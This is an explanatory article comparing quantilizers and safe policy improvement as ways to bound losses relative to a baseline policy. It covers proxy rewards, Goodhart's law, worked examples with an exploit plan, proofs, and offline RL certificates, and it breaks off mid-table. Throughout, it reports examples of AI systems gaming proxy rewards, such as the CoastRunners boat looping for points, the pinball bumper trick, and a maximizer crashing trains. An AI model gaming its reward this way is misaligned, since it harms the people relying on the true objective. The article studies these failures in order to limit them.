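# Quantilizer cost bounds and safe policy improvement guarantees compared

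## What does each guarantee promise?

Quantilization and safe policy improvement (SPI) are two methods for letting an automated decision-maker do better than some trusted way of behaving, called the baseline. Both come with a proven limit, relative to the baseline, on what the decision-maker can lose. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper to address badly specified goals. SPI addresses scarce data and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take.

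### Proxies and hidden costs

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about. The system can't directly measure their true objective, which is what they actually want. They therefore give it a proxy, a score that it can compute and that they expect to rise and fall with the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true objective is to cut total commute time. A designer might well score the cars on average vehicle speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers.

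The hidden cost of an action is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value:

true value = proxy score − hidden cost

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, similarly splits performance into an explicit reward that the system receives and an implicit reward that it does not. The implicit reward is the hidden cost with its sign reversed. In one test task, a video pinball game, the explicit reward is the in-game score, and the implicit reward is a fixed penalty for each moment the ball is trapped between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely. The hidden cost is therefore zero in ordinary play and positive during the trick. Taylor's bound assumes that hidden cost is never negative, which rules out proxies that understate an action's value.

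Large hidden costs occur in practice. Carey recalls a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which counted as fast movement.

### Why the top score tends to be an error

Today, Goodhart's law usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the remark through Keith Hoskin's rewording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular.

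Part of the reason is that searching for high proxy scores also selects for errors. If the proxy is the true value plus some error, an option can score very high because its true value is high, because it has a large error in its favour, or both. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which the true values have a variance of 1 and the proxy adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. The proxy is right on average across all options, but the top scorer out of a hundred is practically certain to have an error of +10.

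That outcome is disappointing but harmless, since among the options with a +10 error the search still favours high true values. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this form regressional and distinguishes it from forms that can do more damage. In the extremal form, selection pushes the system into unusual conditions where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the adversarial form, an agent manipulates the proxy so that selection on it serves the agent's own goals. The paper also describes a causal form, in which an intervention to raise the proxy breaks its link with the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether heavy optimization is useless or harmful depends on how the largest discrepancies between proxy and goal are distributed.

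### A thousand plans

Suppose a baseline picks uniformly at random among 1,000 plans. The proxy is accurate for 999 of them, and their proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining plan is an exploit with a proxy score of 10 and a hidden cost of 100.

| | Chance under the baseline | Proxy score | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary plan | 1 in 1,000 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
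| The exploit | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| Average under the baseline | | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.41 |

The baseline's mean proxy score is (999 × 0.5 + 10) / 1,000, or 0.5095. Its mean hidden cost is 100 / 1,000, or 0.1, and subtracting that leaves a mean true value of 0.4095. An agent that maximizes the proxy always picks the exploit, which scores about twenty times the baseline's mean but has a true value of −90. The best available plan has a true value of 1.

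The baseline runs into the exploit once in a thousand choices, and it does tolerably well because it does not search. Both guarantees depend on staying close, in some sense, to this kind of behaviour.

### Policies, returns and recorded data

Research on safe policy improvement deals with sequences of decisions rather than a single choice of plan, and models them as a Markov decision process. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) gives the standard definition. The process has a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions available in each state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

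A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

return = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 20. The thousand plans fit the same mould, as a process with one state and one step whose reward is the proxy score. The baseline's return is then 0.51.

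Most reinforcement learning works by trial and error in the environment, but that is often not an option. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes a company, hospital or investor that has a batch of data from its current strategy and hopes to find a better one. The manager will usually refuse to deploy an untested policy without some assurance about how it compares with the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that in crop management or clinical testing, the outcome may take years to appear, so a bad update could stay in force for a long time. Learning under these conditions is called offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, which *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) defines as the search for a policy with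 maximal return using a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment.

A fixed dataset also creates a selection problem. If we estimate rewards and transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies and then find the best policy for the estimated process, the search will favour actions that look better than they are, such as one recorded only twice, with a lucky result both times. The error also spreads, because the estimated value of a state is used to estimate the values of the states that lead to it.

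This is the regressional effect again, with estimation error in place of proxy error. More data reduces estimation error but not proxy error. Another ten thousand recorded pinball games would sharpen the estimate of the score that the bumper trick earns, but would not show that the designers object to the trick. SPI addresses estimation error from limited data, while quantilizers address errors in the reward function. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction between offline reinforcement learning, where the data have gaps in coverage, and their own problem, where the reward function itself is wrong.

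### The two promises

A q-quantilizer takes the actions of its baseline, which the literature calls the base distribution, ranks them by proxy score, and samples at random from the top fraction q. Its guarantee is

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's result, states that a quantilizer sampling from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and one sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound holds because a quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so nobody needs to know which actions have hidden costs. In the thousand-plan example, the base distribution's expected hidden cost is 0.1, so with q = 0.1 the quantilizer's is at most 10 × 0.1 = 1.

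An SPI algorithm takes a baseline policy, usually the one that produced the data, together with the recorded data, and outputs a new policy. Its guarantee is

probability that (return of the new policy ≥ return of the baseline policy − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

with both returns taken in the real environment. The confidence parameter δ might be 0.05. The slack ζ is what *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls the admissible performance loss, and because of it, as Galesloot and colleagues note, the new policy need not be an improvement at all. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the certificate for the thousand plans would read: with 95% confidence, the new policy's average proxy score is at least 0.49. SPI algorithms reach such certificates by working out how far estimates from a dataset of a given size are likely to stray.

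The definition varies. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe only if its return is at least the baseline's. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user set any minimum performance, and its algorithm reports that it has found no solution when no candidate passes the test.

### How the promises differ

The quantilizer's bound applies to hidden cost, which is by definition unmeasured, whereas an SPI certificate applies to return, which is a sum of measured rewards. Petrik and colleagues, like Galesloot and colleagues, assume that the true reward function is known and treat only the transition probabilities as uncertain, so their guarantees don't account for anything the reward leaves out. If the reward is a proxy, the certificate covers only the proxy. A policy that always picks the exploit has a return of 10, compared with the baseline's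 0.51. It meets the SPI criterion even with no slack, but its true value is −90.

In "safe policy improvement", "safe" means that the new policy's measured return is close to the baseline's or better. Galesloot and colleagues stress that the usual algorithms assume the baseline is safe and set no lower limit on the actual safety of the resulting policy. Their remedy is to add a "shield", which removes actions that carry too high a risk of reaching states the designers have listed as unsafe. This restores a guarantee about harm, but only for the harms the designers listed.

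The quantilizer's bound has the opposite gap, since it caps the hidden cost but doesn't cover the proxy score. Getting a figure for true value requires subtracting that cap from the score the quantilizer achieves.

The quantilizer's 1/q limits hidden cost to a multiple of the baseline's, while ζ limits a difference from the baseline. If the baseline has no hidden cost, neither does the quantilizer, whatever the value of q; if the baseline's hidden cost doubles, so does the cap. To turn the multiple into an absolute limit, a designer has to know the baseline's average hidden cost, or at least an upper bound on it. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the average error is at most c and the acceptable expected error is r, the quantilizer can sample from the top fraction c/r. For the thousand plans, c is 0.1, so a designer willing to accept an expected hidden cost of 2 can sample from the top 5%.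 The example stipulates the value of 0.1, but a real designer would have to defend an estimate of a hidden cost that the system cannot measure.

The slack ζ allows the same loss whether the baseline is good or bad. It is measured in units of return, so its size is hard to judge without knowing the range of returns. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, so a slack of 0.1 is 10% of the range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.95, unscaled returns run from 0 to 20, and the same slack is 0.5% of the range.

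The two guarantees also involve different sources of randomness. The quantilizer's bound is an expectation over the agent's own random draw. It has no δ and cannot fail because of an unlucky data sample, but it only limits the average cost, so any single draw may still select the exploit and incur the full cost of 100.

In SPI the return already averages over the random choices of the policy and the random behaviour of the environment, and the probability 1 − δ is over the random sampling of the dataset. If a dataset consists of 1,000 draws from the thousand-plan baseline, there is a 37% chance that it never includes the exploit. An algorithm will tend towards the exploit, which scores 10, if the dataset includes it, and otherwise towards some ordinary plan with a score near 1. Two organisations with the same baseline and equally large datasets can therefore end up with very different policies.

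Researchers interpret the probability in two ways. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if it returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion that holds the dataset fixed and takes the probability over the environments that could have produced it. On either interpretation, a given policy is either within ζ of the baseline or not, and running it again does not redraw the dataset. Thomas and colleagues therefore describe "this policy is safe" as a statement of belief given the data, not a fact about the policy. If that belief is wrong, the shortfall recurs every time the policy runs, and the certificate does not limit its size.

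## How does a quantilizer bound hidden cost?

A quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. This cap follows from the exact rule it uses to assign probability to actions.

### Taylor's definition

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. A designer chooses a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. Taylor's q-quantilizer ranks all actions by proxy score, or by expected proxy score if their outcomes are uncertain. Starting from the top, it gives each action a probability of D(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The last action to receive any probability gets whatever is left, which may be less than D(a)/q, and all lower-ranked actions get zero.

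With four actions, the rule works out as follows:

| Rank by proxy score | Base distribution (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 8% | 40% | 100% |
| 2nd | 10% | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| 3rd | 26% | 52% | 0 | 0 |
| 4th | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses the top action with probability 4% / 0.1, or 40%. The second action's probability could be as high as 100%, but only 60% is left, so it gets 60%.

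At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, probability shifts toward higher-ranked actions, and once q is no larger than the top action's base probability, the quantilizer always takes the top action. It then maximizes only over the support of the base distribution, which is the set of actions with nonzero base probability. If D(a) is zero, D(a)/q is also zero, so the quantilizer never takes action a at any value of q.

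A quantilizer needs a rule for actions tied at the edge of the top fraction. Carey follows Taylor in ordering tied actions arbitrarily, so one may get its full share of probability and another none. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. The cost bound is the same under both rules, since neither gives any action a probability above D(a)/q.

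A program can run a quantilizer without listing every possible action. For q = 0.1, it can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, keep the 100 with the highest proxy scores, and pick one of those at random. This procedure satisfies the limit exactly. An action a appears 1,000 × D(a) times on average among the draws, and each draw has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, so the action's overall chance of being picked is at most 10 × D(a). The method needs at least 1/q draws, so it takes a lot of computation when q is small. Sampling from the top millionth takes at least a million draws, unless a more efficient form of search is available.

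### Proof of the bound

Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. The first step of the proof is that

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

Each action above the edge of the top fraction gets its full share of probability, Q(a) = D(a)/q, and each action below the edge gets zero. The action at the edge gets the remaining probability, which can't exceed its full share because the edge is defined as the first point at which full shares would add up to 1 or more. The density ratio Q(a)/D(a), which compares how often the two distributions take the same action, is therefore never above 1/q.

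For the second step, let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a. An agent's expected hidden cost is the sum over all actions of the probability of each action times its cost. Replacing Q(a) by the larger number D(a)/q can only increase that sum:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the base distribution's expected hidden cost, which completes the proof.

The bound requires hidden cost to be zero or more because this step multiplies an inequality by the hidden cost, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Hidden terms that can favour an action need separate treatment, because large hidden costs and benefits could cancel out in the baseline's average but no longer cancel after the quantilizer changes the proportions.

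The proof doesn't use the ranking, so any agent that keeps its density ratios at or below 1/q has the same bound, however it decides which actions to favour. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proves this for agents that multiply each baseline probability by some weight and then rescale the results to sum to 1. For these agents, the average weight under the baseline divided by the highest weight replaces q in the bound. A quantilizer uses a weight of 1 for the top fraction and 0 for everything else, so its average weight is q and its highest is 1.

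The cap also separates quantilizers from satisficers, which accept any action scoring above some threshold. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and discusses a common objection to the informal version, that a satisficer might well build a maximizer because maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. A quantilizer might build one too, but the cap limits how often. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution would build a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose such an action at most once in 10,000 choices.

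### What the thousand plans cost

In the thousand-plan example, only the exploit has a hidden cost, so the expected cost at each q depends entirely on how often the quantilizer picks the exploit.

| q | Plans in the top fraction | Chance of choosing the exploit | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
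| 0.001 (maximization) | 1 | 100% | 100 |

In every row, the expected hidden cost equals the bound of 0.1/q, because all the hidden cost lies on a plan whose probability the quantilizer raises as far as the cap allows. If that plan had ranked last, every quantilizer in the table except the imitator would have given it zero probability. If every plan had carried a hidden cost of 0.1, the expected cost would have been 0.1 at any q. The bound has to cover all these cases, so it is often loose.

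The maximizer incurs the full hidden cost of 100 even though the proxy is right about 999 plans in 1,000. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Its setting has a finite set of world states, a human value function with values between 0 and 1, and an alignment check that an agent passes if its value function disagrees with the human one on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans don't value all states equally and give none of them a value of 1, then a check that tolerates even one wrong state can pass an agent whose optimization drives human value down to its minimum.

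Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The trains collide if both turn. Humans value a collision at 0, but the agent's value function assigns it 1. The function matches human values for the other three switch settings, the best of which is valued at 0.9. An agent that maximizes this function will crash the trains every time. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to build systems that limit optimization, and name quantilizers as an example.

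How much a quantilizer would help at the junction depends on the base distribution. Suppose this distribution comes from human signallers who set the switches for a collision once in 10,000 times. A 0.1-quantilizer would do so once in 1,000 times, because the collision ranks first and gets ten times its base probability. If the base distribution came from setting both switches at random, the base probability of a collision would be a quarter, and even a cautious 0.5-quantilizer would cause a collision half the time.

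### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor's optimality result shows that no other agent with the same cost bound can get a better proxy score.

The first half shows that the cap on individual actions is necessary. Suppose an agent takes an action a* with probability P(a*) greater than D(a*)/q. Let the cost be 1/D(a*) for that action and zero for all others. The baseline's expected cost is D(a*) × 1/D(a*), or 1. The agent's expected cost is P(a*)/D(a*), which is more than 1/q and so breaks the bound. To guarantee the bound whatever the costs are, an agent must therefore keep to the cap on every action.

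For instance, suppose an agent picks one plan out of the thousand 5% of the time, when the cap for q = 0.1 is 1%. If that plan has a hidden cost of 100 and the others have none, the baseline's expected cost is 0.1 and the agent's is 5, five times the permitted maximum. If the agent ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, no multiple of the baseline's average cost can cover it, because that action could have any hidden cost without affecting the average. Carey proves that such an agent has no lower limit on its performance.

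The second half is to find the distribution with the highest expected proxy score among those that respect the cap. Suppose an agent leaves a high-ranking action below its cap while giving some probability to a lower-ranking one. Shifting a little probability from the lower action to the higher one raises the expected proxy score without violating the cap. The agent can keep doing this until every action above a certain point in the ranking has its full D(a)/q and every action below that point has zero probability. It is then a q-quantilizer. The only exception is ties, because moving probability between actions with equal scores doesn't change the expected proxy score.

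### A game against an adversary

So far q has been given in advance. A designer who has an estimate of the baseline's hidden cost can derive q from that estimate, by treating the choice as a game. The agent chooses a probability P(a) for each action. An adversary then chooses the hidden costs. It may choose any costs it likes, provided none is negative and their average under the base distribution is at most k. The agent tries to make its expected true value as high as possible in the worst case:

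choose P to maximize the minimum, over all permitted costs c, of Σ P(a) × (U(a) − c(a))

where U(a) is the proxy score. The adversary is a device for finding a guarantee that holds for every cost function compatible with k.

Carey motivates the limit k by imagining a teacher who writes down a reward and demonstrates the task. The written reward may leave things out, but the demonstrations must reflect whatever it omits. Carey calls the demonstrations "k-adequate" if their average hidden cost is at most k.

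We can think of k as the adversary's budget. Adding one unit of hidden cost to an action uses up D(a) of the budget and lowers the agent's expected true value by P(a). The damage per unit of budget is thus P(a)/D(a), the density ratio. The adversary does best by spending everything on the action where that ratio is highest, for a total damage of k times the highest ratio. The agent's guaranteed true value is therefore

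expected proxy score − k × (highest density ratio)

If the agent keeps the highest ratio at 1/q, then by the optimality argument it gets the highest expected proxy score by using a q-quantilizer. This gives the main guarantee:

expected true value of the q-quantilizer ≥ its expected proxy score − k/q

A smaller q raises the expected proxy score but also increases the penalty k/q, so we need to find the q that gives the best guarantee. If we widen the top fraction slightly to include the next action down the ranking, the new guarantee is a weighted average of the old guarantee and that action's proxy score. Including the action therefore raises the guarantee if its score is above the current guarantee, and lowers it if its score is below. At the best q, the lowest-scoring action included has a proxy score equal to the guarantee.

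If all actions have the same proxy score, the agent gains nothing by departing from the baseline, so q should be 1. If k is zero, the base distribution never takes an action with a hidden cost, and the agent can safely maximize over the support. Otherwise, the best q depends on how steeply the scores rise towards the top of the ranking. If even the best guarantee is worse than the value of doing nothing, the agent should do nothing if it has that option.

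The same guarantee holds if we instead assume that the proxy's average absolute error under the base distribution is at most k. The proxy may then understate the value of some actions, but an adversary would gain nothing by making an action better than its score. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* notes that with this kind of error limit, the best distribution is always a quantilizer.

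### Why an imitation bonus isn't enough

An apparently simpler way to combine optimization with imitation is to give the agent a bonus for doing what the baseline would do. It might choose the action that maximizes

U(a) + λ log D(a)

where λ sets the strength of the bonus. The second term penalizes rare actions, so the agent seems to have a reason to avoid strange plans.

This agent takes a single action a with probability 1, so the density ratio is 1/D(a), and an adversary with a budget of k can assign that action a hidden cost of k/D(a). In the thousand-plan example, the bonus has no effect because every plan has the same base probability and therefore gets the same bonus. The agent picks the exploit, as a pure maximizer would.

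The bonus will steer the agent towards more common actions, but when there are many possible actions, even the common ones may be very rare. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ variants. One that is a million times more likely than average still has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁴, and an agent that always chooses it could have an expected hidden cost of 10¹⁴ times the baseline's. Carey considers the limiting case, where actions form a continuum. Each individual action then has a probability of zero, and an agent that settles on a single one can incur unlimited hidden costs while the baseline's average stays within k. This applies to every method that picks one action to maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation. The published algorithms Carey found that combine reinforcement learning with imitation all use variations on a weighted sum, though Carey notes that their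 designers didn't intend them to cope with errors in the reward function.

Randomizing restores a cap, but the cap may be a poor one. Cross and colleagues use the Boltzmann optimizer as an example of gradual optimization. It multiplies each base probability by e^(s × U(a)), where s is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting distribution maximizes expected proxy score minus a penalty for diverging from the baseline, so it is the randomized counterpart of the imitation bonus.

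With s = 0.5, the Boltzmann optimizer picks the exploit out of the thousand plans about 10% of the time, so its expected hidden cost is about 10. If the exploit's proxy score were 20 instead of 10, that chance would rise to 94%. A 0.1-quantilizer would pick the exploit 1% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the order of the scores. This matters when the proxy is wrong, since an exploit's score may be far outside the ordinary range and the baseline doesn't limit how far.

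### Cutting off the top of the ranking

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can still pick the highest-scoring action, where one would expect the worst exploits. The LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* opens with the question of why a quantilizer shouldn't instead sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th percentile.

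In the thousand-plan example, trimming the ten highest-scoring plans removes the exploit and reduces the expected hidden cost to zero. This works because we know that the exploit is at the top, an assumption that isn't part of the game. The adversary can leave the top ten plans alone and put a hidden cost of 100 on a plan at the 95th percentile. The trimmed agent chooses among 90 plans and picks that one with probability 1/90, so its expected hidden cost is 1.11. An ordinary 0.1-quantilizer chooses among 100 plans, so its expected hidden cost is 1. Trimming makes the worst case slightly worse because it spreads the same total probability over fewer plans, and it also gives up the plans with the highest proxy scores.

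Widening the band to the 89th through 99th percentiles restores the original cap, but the proxy score is still lower than the quantilizer's. Always taking the plan at the 99th percentile is much worse because, like any other deterministic choice among the thousand plans, it can incur the full cost of 100.

To justify trimming, a designer needs some reason to believe that high scores are less reliable than moderate ones. The limit on average error under the baseline doesn't provide one, because it treats errors the same wherever they occur in the ranking. Overstating an action's value by one unit uses the same amount of the adversary's budget at the top of the ranking as in the middle, if the two actions are equally common.

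*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* formalizes one such reason. The agent has a probability distribution over the possible true values of each policy, instead of a single proxy score. The designer also has a limit on the log loss of these predictions, averaged over the base distribution. Log loss is large when a prediction is both confident and wrong.

The adversary uses up little of this limit when it assigns a low true value to a policy whose predicted value is very uncertain, but a lot when the prediction is precise. The agent should therefore avoid the policies with the highest expected value if they are also the most uncertain, and the best distribution in the post's numerical examples sometimes excludes them for this reason. A designer might get such a limit by testing the predictions on labelled examples held back from training, assuming these examples come from the same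 distribution as ordinary policies.

A designer who knew exactly how errors are distributed could go further. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, which describes a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, works through several cases in which the proxy score is the true value plus a random error. In one of them, the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation that varies from action to action. A proxy score of 10 must then be almost entirely error, so it gives almost no information about the action's true value. The expected true value is highest for actions with modest proxy scores and falls back towards the overall average of zero as the score increases further.

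How generally this holds depends on the tails of the error and true-value distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. When both were drawn from a common family of bell-shaped curves, the team found that expected true value kept rising with the proxy score unless the errors had the heavier tail and that tail was heavy enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a more extreme possibility, in which the errors' tail is so much heavier that stricter selection on the proxy lowers the expected true value. A designer would then have good reason to exclude the options with the highest proxy scores.

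There would also be no need to randomize, because the best policy would be to take the action with the highest expected true value given its proxy score. But one reply in the LessWrong discussion warns that small mistakes about the distribution of errors, and especially of true values, can change which percentile is best. The AI Safety Camp team similarly concluded that an agent with the correct beliefs would not fall victim to Goodhart's law, but one that maximizes expected value under slightly wrong beliefs is again maximizing a proxy. A quantilizer needs only one number, the baseline's average hidden cost, but as a result it has to guard against costs anywhere in the ranking.

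## How does safe policy improvement certify a new policy?

A quantilizer's cost bound follows from its sampling rule, but an SPI algorithm has to establish its guarantee from recorded data. In symbols, the SPI criterion is

Pr( ρ(π, M\*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M\*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π is the new policy, π_b is the baseline policy, M\* is the real environment, and ρ(π, M) is the return of π in environment M. Copying the baseline satisfies this trivially, so the algorithm also has to look for a high return. The difficulty is that nobody knows the transition probabilities of M\*. One way round this is to estimate the new policy's return directly from the recorded runs. Another is to consider every environment that fits the data, and a third is to restrict the situations in which the new policy may depart from the old one.

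### Reweighting recorded runs

Importance sampling estimates a new policy's return from runs of the old one, by giving more weight to the runs that the new policy would have produced more often. It multiplies the return of each recorded run by

weight = product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Each factor is a density ratio, the quantity that a quantilizer caps at 1/q. The transition probabilities cancel, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The method therefore needs no model of the environment, and its estimate is right on average as long as the new policy takes no action that the old one never takes. If it does, the estimate errs on the low side, provided returns are never negative.

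An estimate that is right on average can still vary too much to certify a policy. Suppose a new policy picks the exploit from the thousand plans 10% of the time. The baseline picks it 0.1% of the time, so its weight is 100. The exploit's return is 10, so in a dataset of 1,000 draws, each appearance adds 10 × 100 / 1,000, or 1, to the estimated return, and the exploit may well appear twice or not at all. The variation gets worse over many steps because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about a million.

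Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley. They had 100,000 recorded runs of up to 20 steps each, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest single weighted return was about 316, and the largest possible one was over a billion. They compared four ways to compute a 95% lower bound on the new policy's return:

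| Bound | Lower limit on the return |
|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Their own | 0.154 |

The first two bounds depend on the largest possible weighted return, which is so large here that they fall below 0. They are therefore useless, because the return is already known to be at least 0. The new bound replaces any weighted return above a ceiling c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the original. Setting c too low discards too much of the return, while setting it too high makes the bound depend on very large values again. The method therefore uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and computes the bound from the rest. For mountain car, c came to about 100.

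In their policy improvement algorithm, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the runs to search for a promising candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it once. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the lower bound on its return exceeds the user's floor. To meet the SPI criterion, the user would set the floor at the baseline's return minus ζ.

The split is necessary because a search that used the test data would favor policies that pass the test by mistake. If each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ, testing two policies on the same data can raise the chance of a mistake to 2δ, and a realistic search considers far more than two. The search can also overfit and choose a candidate that looks excellent on the search data, the first fifth, but fails the test. One remedy is to consider only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and to choose the proportions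 by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the search data and checking on the rest.

The strict bound tends to be very cautious. A 95% bound may be wrong 5% of the time, but this one was never wrong in 100,000 trials on artificial data with occasional very large values, like those of weighted returns. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer two less cautious tests. One treats the average as normally distributed, and the other, called the bootstrap, estimates its distribution by resampling the data. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, but neither test is guaranteed to achieve that rate on all data. They call algorithms that use these tests "semi-safe". Even the strict version assumes that the environment will keep behaving as it did when the data were collected.

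The algorithm can also run repeatedly, collecting new data with each improved policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* bounded the chance of a mistake over k rounds by 2δ, however large k is. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, though Thomas notes that the actual chance of a mistake may be lower.

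### The worst case over plausible environments

Petrik and colleagues start by estimating transition probabilities from recorded frequencies and working out how wrong the estimates could be. For a state-action pair (a particular action in a particular state) with N recorded visits, they use the limit

e = √( (2/N) × log( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This caps the sum of the absolute errors in the pair's next-state probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for every pair at once, so the real environment is somewhere in the set Ξ of environments that respect all the limits.

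Comparing the new policy's worst return in Ξ with the baseline's best return in Ξ is too strict a test, because it judges the two policies in different environments. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which one state is well understood and another is not. Depending on how the second state behaves, the baseline's return is either 10 or −10, and a better policy's return is either 11 or −9. The better policy's return is 1 higher either way, but it fails the test because its worst return of −9 is below the baseline's best return of 10. The baseline would also fail if compared with itself, since its worst return is −10.

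Their own method, robust baseline regret, compares the two policies within each environment and considers the least favourable comparison:

choose π to maximize the minimum, over all M in Ξ, of ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)

The baseline scores zero on this measure, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the real environment is in Ξ, that policy performs at least as well as the baseline, without any slack.

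The best policy may have to randomize, as a quantilizer does. In one example with two possible environments, one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first environment and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The hard part is finding the least favourable environment. This is easy for a single policy, because an algorithm can take the states one at a time and assume the worst transition probabilities at each. Comparing two policies requires a single set of transition probabilities that makes the new policy's return as low as possible relative to the baseline's. Worse transitions at one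 state lower the new policy's return, but they also lower the baseline's if the baseline passes through that state. Which policy loses more depends on what happens in other states, so the algorithm can't choose the worst case for each state separately.

The proof encodes Boolean satisfiability, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Uncertain transitions represent the truth values. Petrik and colleagues set the rewards so that the new policy can get −1 while the baseline gets +1 only if the chosen values make the formula true. Finding out whether the gap can reach −2 therefore determines whether the formula can be made true.

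The difficulty disappears if the consequences of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and only the new policy's worst case has to be computed. Petrik and colleagues use this assumption as an approximation, since data gathered by the baseline should describe its own actions best. In a simulated battery-trading problem, the approximate method gave the best results in most cases.

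Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation fails when the baseline takes every available action at least some of the time. The method then treats all its estimates as exact, even those based on one or two visits, and becomes ordinary optimization. They also report that the safety test required for the method's guarantee failed every time in their experiments.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

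Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, is much simpler to compute. It counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data and compares the count with a threshold, N∧. For any pair below the threshold, the new policy must take the action exactly as often as the baseline does. The algorithm optimizes the policy over the remaining pairs.

The central calculation, called the projection step, turns estimated action values into a policy that respects this rule. The following example uses a threshold of 20:

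| Action | Baseline | Visits | Estimated value | Ordinary optimization | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
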